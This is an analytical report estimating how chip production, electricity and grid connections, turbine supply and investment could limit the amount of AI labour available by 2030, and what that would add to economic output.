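In an emergency, chipmakers could also return to older factories. Chinese companies make 7-nanometre chips without EUV tools. Patel argues that this route would greatly reduce performance, since older processes put less computing on each chip and moving data between chips is slow. To show how large the loss could be, he cited a roughly 20-fold gap in inference speed between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. But he also said that those two generations use the same class of manufacturing process, so the gap came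 mostly from design and networking. He conceded that some of those improvements could carry over to older processes.

The ceiling limits gigawatts of chips, but the AI labour each gigawatt supplies could still grow. If operations per watt keep rising by 28% a year, 200 GW of chips made in 2030 would perform 2.7 times as many operations as 200 GW made in 2026. Better memory and software could make tokens per gigawatt rise even faster, as they have recently.

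### How the ceiling compares with recent growth

The computing capacity that chipmakers sell has grown 2.5-fold a year, through both more chips and better chips. Because newer chips are larger and use more power, quantity is better measured in gigawatts than in number of chips. If operations per watt improve 1.28-fold a year, the gigawatts of chips sold must grow 1.95-fold to give 2.5-fold growth in computing capacity. On this split, roughly three-quarters of the growth has come from more gigawatts of chips and a quarter from more operations per watt.

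New chip designs also spread quickly. Epoch AI found that by January 2026 a single chip, the B300, accounted for most of the computing capacity Nvidia was selling.

Sales had not clearly slowed by late 2026. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October. If computing power per dollar rose by its usual 30% that year, the computing power Nvidia sold grew about 2.7-fold, or less if higher prices accounted for part of the revenue growth.

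To compare this with Patel's ceiling takes a starting point. He estimated that the United States would add about 20 GW of AI capacity in 2026. If that is 72% of the world total, as for all compute added since 2022, the world will add about 28 GW. The table shows how fast production would have to grow from there to reach various levels in 2030:

| Assumption | Chips made in 2030 (GW) | Growth in gigawatts per year | Growth in computing per year |
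| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel's ceiling, half for AI | 100 | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| More and better EUV tools, half for AI | 128 | 1.5-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Patel's ceiling, all for AI | 200 | 1.6-fold | 2.1-fold |
| More and better EUV tools, all for AI | 255 | 1.7-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Recent sales trend continues | 410 | 2.0-fold | 2.5-fold |

Continuing the recent trend would take twice as many EUV tools as Patel's calculation allows, even if none were used to make chips for phones and PCs. Growth in chip production will therefore probably slow before 2030. But in every row of the table, the computing capacity produced each year still grows at least 1.8-fold a year, which is very fast for heavy industry.

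TSMC's own forecast implies a similar pace. In January 2026, it expected its revenue from AI processors to grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage each year over a five-year period. If revenue grows in proportion to the gigawatts of chips made, growth of 57% a year and the usual gain in operations per watt would double the total computing capacity of the chips TSMC makes each year. Capacity would grow more slowly if part of the revenue growth came from higher prices. In July, Wei said the outlook had strengthened but declined to give a new number. When analysts asked in October 2025 how such growth could keep up with the rapid rise in tokens processed, TSMC answered that each generation of chips handles far more tokens, according to a summary by VectorShift.

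Much of the growth up to 2030 would come from AI chips taking a larger share of EUV tools. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, the 28 GW of 2026 would occupy about 100 tools, roughly a third of those installed. This is approximate because many of the chips are Blackwells, which use an older process than Rubin. To reach Patel's ceiling, the number of tools has to rise about 2.3-fold and AI's share of them threefold. Once AI has most of the tools, its chip production can grow only as fast as the number of tools. With 110 new tools a year and about 755 installed, that is 15% a year, plus any gains from better tools and chips.

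Even that slower pace is above the roughly 10% a year that the example country's AI labour would need after ten years. But chip production can reach these levels only if nothing disrupts the factories.

### If production in Taiwan stopped

Most of TSMC's advanced factories are in Taiwan. Patel estimated that if a war or blockade shut them down, the world could add only 10 to 20 GW of AI chips a year at the end of the decade, mainly from Intel and Samsung. That would be a tenth or less of his ceiling, and below the 28 GW estimated for 2026.

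Existing chips outside Taiwan would keep running until they wore out. Suppose the world has 100 GW of AI chips when production in Taiwan stops, roughly what it would have at the end of 2027 on the path to Patel's ceiling. If chips last five years, 20 GW of new chips a year would be just enough to maintain the stock, and with 10 GW it would shrink. Newer chips and more efficient models could still increase the amount of AI labour for a while. Patel also expected such a shock to shrink the world economy, in which case making up for missing workers would no longer be the main problem.

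Factories elsewhere could not fill the gap quickly. TSMC's engineers might be able to leave Taiwan, but they would need new factories, and the EUV tools used in them contain chips from Taiwan. TSMC has committed a total of $265 billion to Arizona and is also considering Texas. But it has given no firm schedule for the latest $100 billion, and it plans to build 18 or 19 advanced factories and packaging plants over the next several years, 13 of them in Taiwan.

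## How fast power and data centres can be added

A new AI chip does no work until someone installs it in a building with enough electricity to run it. Warnings that AI will run out of power can refer to four different limits:

- the electricity that power stations generate over a whole year
- the capacity they have in the busiest hour of the year
- the lines and substations that carry power to the site
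- the data centre itself, with its transformers, cooling and skilled workers

In 2026, projects mostly wait for a connection to the grid. Long delays for transformers and gas turbines make this worse.

### Yearly generation and peak capacity

Yearly electricity generation is the least serious limit. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centres' consumption in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh). A constant load of one gigawatt (GW) uses 8.76 TWh a year, so data centres drew an average of about 55 GW.

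The IEA expects the world's electricity consumption to grow by about 1,100 TWh a year, from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030 (Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*). Data centres account for only about a tenth of that growth. The IEA expects renewable output alone to rise by about 1,000 TWh a year (*Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*). In the United States, where data centres are a major cause of growth, it expects consumption to rise by just under 2% a year (*The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*). That is more than twice the rate of the past decade, but slow compared with the growth of AI.

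Peak capacity is a harder limit in some places. A grid needs enough power stations to meet demand in its busiest hour, and data centres that run day and night add to that demand. In the UK, 140 proposed data centres could together need 50 GW, which is 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

Spencer and Singh (2026) give a similar example from Texas in the IEA report *Key Questions on Energy and AI*. Large users, mostly data centres, had asked the state's grid operator for 63 GW of connections by December 2024 and more than 230 GW by January 2026. Record demand in Texas is 85 GW.

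Most of those 230 GW will probably never be built, because a developer that needs one site can apply in several places and keep whichever connection comes first. Spencer and Singh therefore warn against using queues to forecast demand. Speculative projects still do harm, because grid operators have to study them along with the real ones.

### Why the power line takes longer than the building

A data centre occupies one plot of land, and its owner can reuse an earlier design and open the building in stages. Spencer and Singh estimate that it takes one to two years from start to delivery. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026), an article on the IEA's latest outlook, gives two to three years for a data centre and about twice as long for a high-voltage line or a substation.

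A power line takes longer partly because it crosses many people's land, often in several districts, and any of the owners may object. Before work begins, the grid operator also has to calculate whether the new demand would overload existing equipment, and which upgrades would prevent that. The same staff do these calculations for new power stations. If a project near the front of the queue drops out, they may have to repeat them for the projects behind it.

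After that, the project needs transformers, which change the voltage between the line and the site. They used to arrive in 6 to 12 months, according to O'Sullivan, but now take two to four years. The table combines his figures with Spencer and Singh's:

| What a project needs | Typical wait |
| --- | --- |
| Data-centre building | 1 to 3 years |
| Transformers | 2 to 4 years, and up to 5 for the largest |
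| New high-voltage line or substation | 4 to 6 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| Grid connection where queues are long | 5 to 10 years |
| Large expansion of a grid | 10 to 15 years |

These waits overlap, so a site's opening date depends on the longest one. A company that applies for a connection in early 2027 and waits six years gets its power in early 2033. If it also starts building in 2027, the building may stand empty for four years.

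Grid power for 2030 therefore has to come mostly from connections that companies requested by about 2025. TSMC's managers say the big cloud companies planned that far ahead. Newer companies without reserved connections have to rent from them or find power some other way.

The building can also cause delays. Between 2020 and 2025, the power AI servers draw in a given space rose 11-fold, and Spencer and Singh expect another fourfold rise by 2027. A single rack could then draw as much power as 65 households at peak demand. Almost all of that power turns into heat, which an older building may not be able to remove because new cooling is hard to add later. Skilled workers are also limited, because data centres, substations and power stations all need the same electricians.

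### The IEA's forecast for 2030

In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA expects data centres to use about 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, twice the current level (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). That would be about 3% of the world's electricity demand. The 1,000 TWh figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, 2026, *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns*) and is slightly higher than the 950 TWh that Spencer and Singh projected in April.

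O'Sullivan reports that the IEA expects 120 GW of new data-centre capacity by the end of the decade, more than three-quarters of it for AI servers. Satellite images show 93 large AI sites under construction, which together will need around 50 GW. So builders have already started on more than half of the roughly 90 GW expected for AI.

An extra 515 TWh a year is an average of 59 GW, about half of the 120 GW of new capacity. Owners often ask for a larger connection than they need at first, and they fill their buildings with servers gradually. A gigawatt of announced capacity therefore adds less AI labour in its first years than it would if fully used.

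The IEA measured a 17% rise in electricity use across all data centres in 2025, and a 50% rise in those built for AI. Capacity at the most advanced AI sites more than tripled in 18 months, which is roughly a doubling each year. Sales of AI chips, measured in gigawatts, also nearly doubled each year, so construction of the largest sites has roughly kept up with chip sales.

The IEA expects growth to slow from here, with AI data centres using a little over three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, or about 25% more each year. If operations per watt keep improving by 28% a year, their computing would grow 1.6-fold a year, or about tenfold over the five years. Based on the supply of EUV tools, chip production could grow 1.8- to 2.2-fold a year.

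Spencer and Singh, however, base their forecast on the number of servers the computer industry expects to ship, with an allowance for bottlenecks, so it is not a ceiling on power. In the IEA's central case, the industry adds around 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030, not counting cooling. Patel expects the United States alone to add about that much AI capacity in 2026. If he is right, the central case has hardly any growth in yearly additions for the rest of the decade.

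The IEA also has a "Lift-Off" case, in which companies adopt AI faster and gradually overcome the bottlenecks. In the 2025 version of this case, data centres' electricity use triples by 2030. Spencer and Singh now think the next few years will be closer to their central case, because bottlenecks have tightened, but they consider faster growth after 2030 quite possible.

### Whether developers can get round the grid

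Patel and Epoch AI expect AI developers to find the power they need. Developers can buy gas turbines and batteries, use less electricity when the grid is short of power, and pay far more for it than other users. Others expect a power shortage to stop the growth of AI by 2030. In *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, Morales (2026) draws on the IEA's outlook to take a milder position, that the bottleneck is power grids rather than chips.

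Expansion is unlikely to halt, given the 50 GW already under construction. The main disagreement is over how much power developers can add beyond what the grid supplies.

The most common way to bypass the grid is to burn natural gas on site. Companies plan over 100 GW of gas plants for this purpose, mostly in the United States, according to Spencer and Singh. Developers can also use gas temporarily, until a site connects to the grid. One site in Tennessee started with more than 400 MW of turbines and scaled them down once it had a 150 MW grid connection and batteries.

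Few of the on-site gas plants planned for data centres exist yet. The IEA used satellites to track 63 of them, with a total capacity of 50 GW. In February 2025, nearly 90% of that capacity was still at the planning stage. A year later that share had fallen to 75%, but the completed share was still about 5%, or 2.5 GW. The IEA expects on-site gas to power only 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030.

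One problem is reliability. Data centres usually aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes without it per year. A gas turbine is available only 85% to 95% of the time, because of breakdowns and maintenance. The owner of a 1 GW site therefore has to buy spare turbines. If each turbine supplies 100 megawatts, is available 95% of the time and fails independently of the others, the expected time per year with less than 1 GW is:

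| Turbines | Total capacity | Time with less than 1 GW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0 GW | 146 days |
| 13 | 1.3 GW | 27 hours |
| 15 | 1.5 GW | 28 minutes |
| 16 | 1.6 GW | 3 minutes |

Sixteen turbines meet the target. Spencer and Singh similarly estimate that a site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, or more, for each gigawatt of demand. A gas pipeline failure would stop all the turbines at once, including the spares, so some owners store liquid fuel on site.

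AI servers also change their power use faster than turbines can follow. One group of servers used for training went from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. A typical small turbine takes about five minutes to reach full output after starting, and once running it can change its output by about half its capacity per minute. Developers need batteries to cover the difference.

The turbine shortage is a bigger obstacle. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW a year. American buyers ordered about 54 GW in 2025. Foreign buyers placed nearly 60% of the world's orders, so the total was roughly 130 GW, more than two years of production. Only about a tenth of the American orders were directly for data centres.

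That small share leaves AI developers a lot of room to outbid other buyers. If half the world's yearly turbine production went to data centres, and each gigawatt of demand needed 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, gas could power another 15 to 23 GW of data centres every year. But buyers have already reserved most of the turbines for the next few years. A developer that wanted turbines sooner would have to buy another customer's place in the queue, and some of those customers are utilities that need the turbines to keep the local grid reliable.

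Solar power could add to this. Its worldwide output is growing by more than 600 TWh a year, equivalent to 68 GW running around the clock. Solar panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their rated power on average, so a 1 GW site would need at least 4 GW of panels, large batteries for the night and a lot of land.

Nuclear power will mostly come too late. Developers have plans or agreements for 45 GW of small modular reactors, a compact type of nuclear plant, but the first should start only around 2030. Existing nuclear plants can supply power sooner under contract, but this redirects power from other customers rather than adding to the supply.

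### The cost of electricity and the cost of idle chips

Developers can outbid other users because electricity is a small part of what AI computing costs. Spencer and Singh put the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its chips, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times the cost of a nuclear power station. Spreading $45,000 over five years, roughly the life of the chips, gives $9,000 a year. The table adds the cost of running one kilowatt all year at four electricity prices from the same report:

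| Price of electricity | Cost per kilowatt per year | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $60 per megawatt-hour (cheapest American grid power) | $530 | 6% |
| $150 (average for industry in the EU) | $1,310 | 13% |
| $200 (on-site gas in the US, with unreliable turbines) | $1,750 | 16% |
| $300 (most expensive on-site gas in Europe) | $2,630 | 23% |

Suppose a developer can get on-site gas power now at $200 per megawatt-hour or wait a year for grid power at $60. Gas costs an extra $1,230 per kilowatt each year. If the chips are already in the building, leaving them idle for a year wastes $9,000 per kilowatt, enough to cover the extra cost of gas for more than seven years.

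A careful developer would wait to buy the chips until it had power for them, but it would still lose the income from a year of operation. Five-year contracts bring in $9,700 to $18,700 per kilowatt a year, so the lost income is at least as large as the cost of idle chips. The sixteen turbines in the example are also affordable. At $2,000 per kilowatt, they cost $3.2 billion, compared with $40 billion to $50 billion for the data centre.

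Patel and Epoch AI are right that even very expensive power would hardly change the cost of a day of AI labour. But a higher bid cannot make a factory deliver a turbine this year that it has promised to someone else, and it does little to speed up a permit. Paying more helps most where the equipment already exists and another buyer would give it up.

### Using the grid outside its busiest hours

More projects can also be connected to the existing grid. More than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting in connection queues worldwide, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that flexible connections and better grid technology could make room for up to 1,600 GW of them in the near term.

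With a flexible, or "non-firm", connection, a data centre gets power sooner but agrees to use less when the grid is short of power. This works because operators size the grid for a few extreme hours a year, so part of it is unused the rest of the time. A site that switched off completely for 100 hours a year would lose 1.1% of its computing time. If chips cost $9,000 per kilowatt per year, that idle time would cost about $100 per kilowatt, far less than waiting a year for a full connection.

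Batteries or backup generators could cover some of the hours when a data centre has to reduce its use of grid power, and an operator with several sites could move work to another region. But the grid's busiest hours may also be busy hours for AI, and moving work requires spare chips elsewhere. Some sites would also have to reduce their use for much more than 100 hours, because the line that serves them is overloaded for much of the year.

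The IEA's forecast is for about 18 GW of new AI capacity a year, of which on-site gas supplies perhaps 3 to 5 GW. This total could rise to between 28 and 38 GW a year if data centres eventually took half the world's turbines, and flexible connections and solar power could push it higher. It would still be well below the 100 GW or more of AI chips that the world's EUV tools could make in 2030 using half their time.

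Power is therefore more likely than EUV tools to limit AI at the end of the decade. In the next year or two, memory may limit it as much as power does. According to Spencer and Singh, current production of high-bandwidth memory is enough for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year until the end of 2027.

### Local opposition and permits

Developers could avoid crowded grids by building elsewhere, but they have mostly stayed near cities. Of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city with at least 100,000 people, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a set of slides on the April report. Many people therefore live close enough to these sites to object to them.

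Some residents oppose data centres because they worry about electricity bills, the environment and other things. In the second quarter of 2025, opposition blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by Spencer and Singh. At $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, that is 2 to 2.5 GW. If opposition affected as much capacity every quarter, the total would be 8 to 10 GW a year, about half of what the IEA expects AI to add worldwide. But many of these projects are only delayed, and some developers will find another site.

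A data centre's effect on residents' bills depends on the local grid. Where power stations and lines have spare capacity, a large new customer helps to pay for them and can lower everyone's prices. Where capacity is tight, the utility has to build more, and other customers pay for part of it unless regulators make the data centre cover the cost. If buyers bid up the price of turbines, utilities would also pay more for new power stations, which would strengthen residents' opposition to data centres.

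The federal government has tried to speed up permits, and at least 37 states offered tax incentives for data centres in late 2025. But cities and counties make most land-use decisions, and state regulators decide on many power lines and electricity charges. The Congress elected in November 2026 therefore has less influence over a typical project than state and local officials do. Opponents can also press states to withdraw their tax incentives, which would raise costs without stopping construction.

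Other countries would welcome some of this investment. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. India adopted new tax incentives in 2026. Companies have proposed almost 10 GW of projects in the Middle East and more than 6 GW in Southeast Asia. The Middle Eastern projects carry an extra risk because, according to the IEA, data centres have been targets in conflict zones.

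### China

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has more experience of building power stations quickly. Yet it has only about 10% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, largely because American export controls limit its access to the best chips. A shortage of electricity is therefore unlikely to be holding China back.

The Chinese government supports the sector. In 2025 it registered 42 clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips each, and it is improving the fibre-optic network that connects cities in the east with data centres in the west. But senior officials, including President Xi Jinping, have warned against building too much, and developers have cancelled many projects, as Spencer and Singh report.

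Kitson adds that coal will supply nearly half of the electricity for China's AI data centres. If China could buy or make more advanced chips, it could probably connect them faster than the United States. Using less efficient chips would also be less of a problem there, as long as the country had electricity to spare.

### Whether the money runs out first

Spencer and Singh estimate that meeting the IEA's forecast would require $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030, an average of $780 billion a year. The largest cloud companies and some newer firms that specialise in renting out AI chips planned to invest $715 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres. That was 75% more than the year before. Meeting the forecast would therefore require little more than the current rate of spending.

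At $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, that $715 billion pays for 14 to 18 GW, so the 28 GW worldwide implied by Patel's estimate for the United States may be too high for 2026. The gap could be smaller, because other companies also invest and some of them buy cheaper chips.

Faster growth would need much more money from outside the industry. The big cloud companies used to pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses generate, but in 2026 their investment will use almost all of that cash. Another 75% rise would bring their investment to about $1.25 trillion in 2027. If their cash income stayed the same, they would have to raise more than $500 billion, compared with the roughly $200 billion AI companies borrowed in 2025.

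Investors were already cautious early in 2026. The combined market value of the main cloud companies rose by about $2 trillion between March and October 2025 and then stopped growing. The newer chip-rental firms lost almost all their gains. By November 2026, investors had become more optimistic about at least one AI developer. TechCentral reported that Anthropic had made a strong stock-market debut, although its value had since slipped below $2 trillion. At about that value, selling new shares worth 5% of the company would raise around $100 billion, enough to build 2 to 2.5 GW of data-centre capacity.

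Customers ultimately have to pay for the computing. At the prices of 2026's five-year contracts, a gigawatt costs an AI developer $9.7 billion to $18.7 billion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $30 billion in the spring would have covered 1.6 to 3.1 GW if spent entirely on computing. Renting 10 GW would cost it $97 billion to $187 billion a year for computing alone. Its revenue could cover that if it keeps growing several-fold a year, but companies that use AI heavily had begun to slow their spending by November.

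Money would very probably run out before EUV tools did. Building 100 GW of AI data centres in 2030 would cost $4 trillion to $5 trillion at current prices, or roughly 3% to 4% of the world's yearly output. That is more than the IEA expects the world to invest in data centres over five years. Investors might provide that much if AI labour were already earning trillions of dollars. Otherwise, companies would stop ordering chips and turbines long before the factories reached their limits.

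## How much AI labour the planned chips and power could supply by 2030

By 2030, power and data centres will probably limit AI more tightly than chip factories, so it makes sense to count AI labour per gigawatt. One gigawatt running day and night delivers 24 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, which gives

worker-equivalents per GW = 24 million ÷ kWh per workday

The electricity needed for a workday of AI labour can be estimated from the price of tokens or from the output of a rack of chips. The two initial estimates differ by a factor of 50 or more. This report combines the two methods in its own calculation. None of the sources for the inputs uses them to estimate economic output, and several of the inputs are rough.

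### An estimate from token prices

An engineer published a model online in 2026 that works backwards from what customers pay. Providers spend part of their revenue on running the models, and part of that spending goes on electricity. With the model's average inputs, the steps are:

| Step | Input | Running result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per workday | 12 million | 12 million tokens |
| Price of tokens | $1.40 per million | $16.80 |
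| Share of revenue spent on running the models | 60% | $10.08 |
| Electricity's share of that spending | 12% | $1.21 |
| Price of electricity | $0.06 per kWh | 20 kWh |

At 20 kWh per workday, a gigawatt supplies about 1.2 million worker-equivalents. (People work about 250 days a year and chips can run on all 365, so a gigawatt could match 1.7 million employees if the work could wait for weekends. The counts below leave this out.)

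The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew each input at random from a range, hundreds of times, to show the spread of possible results. Tokens per workday ranged from 0.5 to 70 million and token prices from $0.05 to $9 per million. On average, a billion worker-equivalents needed about 5,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, or 18% of the world's electricity consumption in 2025. The inputs in the table give the same answer at 250 workdays a year.

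The first version of the model was far more pessimistic. It assumed 140 million tokens per workday at $5 per million, or $700 a day, compared with $400 for an employee at $50 an hour. With the other inputs as they are now, a workday would have taken 840 kWh, and a gigawatt would have supplied only 29,000 worker-equivalents. A reader then pointed the author to SemiAnalysis's costs for real agent work. The author cut both the token count and the price, which lowered the electricity estimate about 40-fold, but kept a wide range because an analyst's tasks are unusually easy to split up and check.

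In the revised model, AI would need about 11,000 TWh of electricity a year to do half the world's work at 15 million tokens per workday. The author assumed that the world could add 1,000 TWh of annual generation each year for four years. Electricity use rises in proportion to tokens, so the resulting 4,000 TWh would support only about 5.5 million tokens per workday. The author concluded that token use would have to stay around 10 million, but by the model's own numbers that would take about 7,300 TWh a year.

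But two of the other inputs are probably too high. The 60% share comes from profit margins that OpenAI and Anthropic reported for 2025 or forecast around then. Anthropic's margin on inference has since passed 70%, so it spends less than 30% of its inference revenue on running its models.

The 12% share rests partly on an estimate that a 1 GW data centre spends $1.3 billion a year on electricity, which works out at 15 cents per kWh. The calculation then inconsistently divides by a price of 6 cents. At 6 cents, electricity makes up only about 6% of the cost of an AI data centre.

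Each of these changes halves the estimate, so together they reduce it from 20 kWh to about 5 kWh. Half the world's work would then take roughly 2,800 TWh, less than the 4,000 TWh of new generation. But 2,800 TWh is still more than five times the growth in data centres' electricity use that the IEA expects by 2030.

Rental contracts provide a check that does not depend on electricity's share of costs. At 2026 prices for five-year contracts, an AI developer pays $27 million to $51 million a day for a gigawatt of capacity. If a workday of AI labour costs the developer about $5 to provide (30% of $16.80), each day's rent covers 5 to 10 million workdays.

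### An estimate from chips

Supermicro, which builds AI servers, lists an operating power of 125 to 135 kilowatts for a rack of 72 GB200 chips. Cooling and other equipment need additional power. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 GW of power for computing equipment and 20.4 GW in total, or 1.3 times as much. For individual sites, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that total power is about 1.2 times computing power for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 times for others. At 1.3 times, a rack needs about 170 kilowatts in total.

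The output of an average rack follows from Epoch AI's totals for the 48,000 Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025, if the GB300 racks among them draw about the same power. For the same workday of 12 million tokens:

| Prompt length (tokens) | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second | Time for one workday | Electricity | Worker-equivalents per GW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25,000 | 125,000 | 3.25 million | 3.7 seconds | 0.17 kWh | 140 million |
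| 128,000 | 10,400 | 1.34 million | 8.9 seconds | 0.42 kWh | 57 million |

Because Epoch AI's totals count only output tokens, it is easy to divide 12 million by the 10,400 output tokens in the second row by mistake. That would lead to an estimate of 54 kWh, which is 129 times too high.

### Why the estimates differ

The chip-based figures are 50 to 120 times lower than the original 20 kWh. The two corrections to the price-based estimate account for a factor of four. The rest of the gap exists because the racks in the table run a fairly small model under ideal conditions.

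| What differs in practice | Effect on electricity per workday |
| --- | --- |
| A larger model, at Epoch AI's guess for GPT-5.5 | × 3.75 |
| Chips reach 30% of their peak speed instead of 65% | × 2.2 |
| Many of the chips are older and less efficient | × 1.6 |
| All three together | × 13 |

The figure for older chips comes from comparing the average power needed by all chips sold up to the end of 2025, 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, with the figure for a GB200 rack, about 0.94. Multiplying by 13 raises the chip-based estimate to between 2.3 and 5.5 kWh, a range that includes the corrected price-based estimate of 5 kWh. Epoch AI's earlier count of 15 workdays per chip per day works out to 2.4 kWh, near the bottom of the range.

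This agreement is partly luck. If chips reached only 5% of their peak speed, the low end of the range for chips that serve users, the estimate would be 14 to 33 kWh. The estimate could also be several times lower if the racks reused cached input, which Epoch AI's calculation leaves out. For office work that AI already does well, a reasonable middle estimate is 5 kWh, or 4.8 million worker-equivalents per gigawatt.

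A cheaper model could make the lower figures realistic if it can do the same work. Kimi K2.6, the model in the rack calculation, scored 8 points below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's capability index. If Kimi needed 3.75 times as many attempts per finished task as the larger model, the extra attempts would cancel out its advantage in cost per token. For tasks that Kimi finishes just as reliably, a gigawatt supplies almost four times as much AI labour as it would with the larger model.

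### How much of the new capacity would do AI labour

The IEA expects about 90 GW of new capacity for AI by the end of the decade. Data centres do not use all of their capacity all the time, and different sources suggest different rates of use:

- The IEA's forecast of electricity use implies that data centres of all kinds will draw an extra 59 GW on average. If three-quarters of that goes to AI, as with capacity, AI's extra draw is 44 GW.
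- Gartner, a research firm, expects AI servers to use close to half of all data-centre electricity by 2030, up from about 20% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Applied to the IEA's totals, this is an increase of about 46 GW for the servers alone, or 60 GW with cooling at the ratio of 1.3.
- Epoch AI finds that AI data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. For 90 GW, that is 54 to 72 GW.

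A draw of 54 GW, or 60% of capacity, is close to the middle of these figures.

Only inference supplies AI labour. It took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, but that share could easily change. Epoch AI expects a model's lifetime inference to take about as much compute as its training, so if experiments took twice as much as training, inference would get only a quarter of the total. Paying customers could also push the share well above half, especially if investors start to demand profits.

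The table shows how many worker-equivalents the new capacity could supply with the models and chips of 2026:

| Estimate | kWh per workday | A quarter for inference (13.5 GW) | Half (27 GW) | Four-fifths (43 GW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious: 240 million tokens per workday | 100 | 3 million | 6.5 million | 10 million |
| Price-based, as published | 20 | 16 million | 32 million | 51 million |
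| Middle | 5 | 65 million | 130 million | 210 million |
| Chip-based: Kimi K2.6 with long prompts | 0.42 | 770 million | 1.5 billion | 2.5 billion |

The cautious estimate uses SemiAnalysis's total token use per employee instead of its costs for selected tasks. Chips already in use would raise all these numbers by at most a third. Epoch AI estimates that these chips need 30 GW of power, and many will wear out before 2030.

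About 3.5 billion people are in work worldwide. In the middle estimate, with half the capacity used for inference, AI would supply labour equal to 4% of this workforce. If a quarter of all work can be done remotely, that equals 15% of the work that people could do remotely. The chip-based estimate far exceeds all such work, so suitable work would run out before computing did.

These figures all measure what the capacity could do, and the record so far suggests that actual AI labour will be lower. At the end of 2025, the five largest developers had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents serving users. At the same 60% draw and 5 kWh per workday, those chips could have matched about 13 million workers, but employment statistics show no displacement on that scale. Models were weaker then, and much of their use did not replace anyone's work. Under the cautious estimate, the same chips would have matched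 only 650,000 workers, which is more consistent with the statistics.

### Better models and harder work

Both models and chips will change between 2026 and 2030. The average chip in the new capacity will date from around 2028. If energy efficiency improves at the usual 28% a year, that chip will perform about 1.6 times as many operations per kilowatt-hour as a 2026 chip.

More efficient models could increase the supply of AI labour much more. The computing needed for a fixed task has fallen about threefold a year, with a range of 1.5- to 6.8-fold. Four more years at the threefold rate would cut it 81-fold, raising the middle estimate from 130 million worker-equivalents to 10.5 billion, three times the world's workforce. Even at the slowest rate in the range, the total would reach about 660 million, or three-quarters of all remote work.

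The IEA reports an even faster fall, with software and hardware improvements together cutting the energy per AI task at least tenfold a year. Data centres' electricity use still grew because people used AI more and moved to more energy-intensive uses. According to the IEA, video generation, reasoning and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text.

The efficiency gains therefore apply only to work that doesn't get harder. If AI keeps doing the office tasks of 2026, chips and power will almost certainly stop limiting it before 2030. If developers use the savings to take on harder work instead, a workday of AI labour may still take 5 kWh in 2030.

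The energy model uses an eight-hour workday because it is long enough to be economically meaningful and short enough to measure, with the caveat that AI work may not come in human-sized units. Eight one-hour tasks can take fewer tokens than one eight-hour task, which needs more planning and correction. If companies can split a job between small, specialised models, electricity per workday could be lower than any average from today's agents.

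### What this would do to output

The growth-accounting formula given at the start, Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6, converts worker-equivalents into output. Adding 130 million worker-equivalents to the world's 3.5 billion workers raises L by 3.7% and output by 2.2%. This calculation holds technology and ordinary capital constant and leaves the AI chips out of K.

This treats a worker-equivalent as a perfect substitute for an average worker. Suppose instead that AI can do only the quarter of work that people can do remotely, that the elasticity of substitution between this work and the rest is 0.5, and that people stay in their present jobs. The 130 million worker-equivalents then add 15% to remote work and nothing to the rest, and output rises by 2.0%.

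Most of the AI labour would probably go to rich countries, where wages are higher, so the table gives the rise in output by 2030 both with the AI labour spread over the whole world and with all of it in the OECD, which has about 650 million people in work. In both cases, half the capacity goes to inference.

| Worker-equivalents | World, perfect substitution | World, a quarter of work | OECD, perfect substitution | OECD, a quarter of work |
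| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.5 million | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 32 million | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| 130 million | 2.2% | 2.0% | 12% | 7% |
| 1.5 billion | 24% | 11% | 105% | 17% |

The fact that AI can do only a quarter of all work hardly matters while AI labour is scarce, because there is still plenty of suitable work left, but it severely limits output gains once AI labour is abundant. With 1.5 billion worker-equivalents of AI labour in the OECD, output would double if AI could substitute perfectly for workers in every job. With AI limited to a quarter of the work, output would rise by 17%, close to the ceiling of 19%. If AI took over all remote work and all the workers who had done it moved into the remaining jobs, the ceiling would rise to 41%, but few of them could retrain by 2030.

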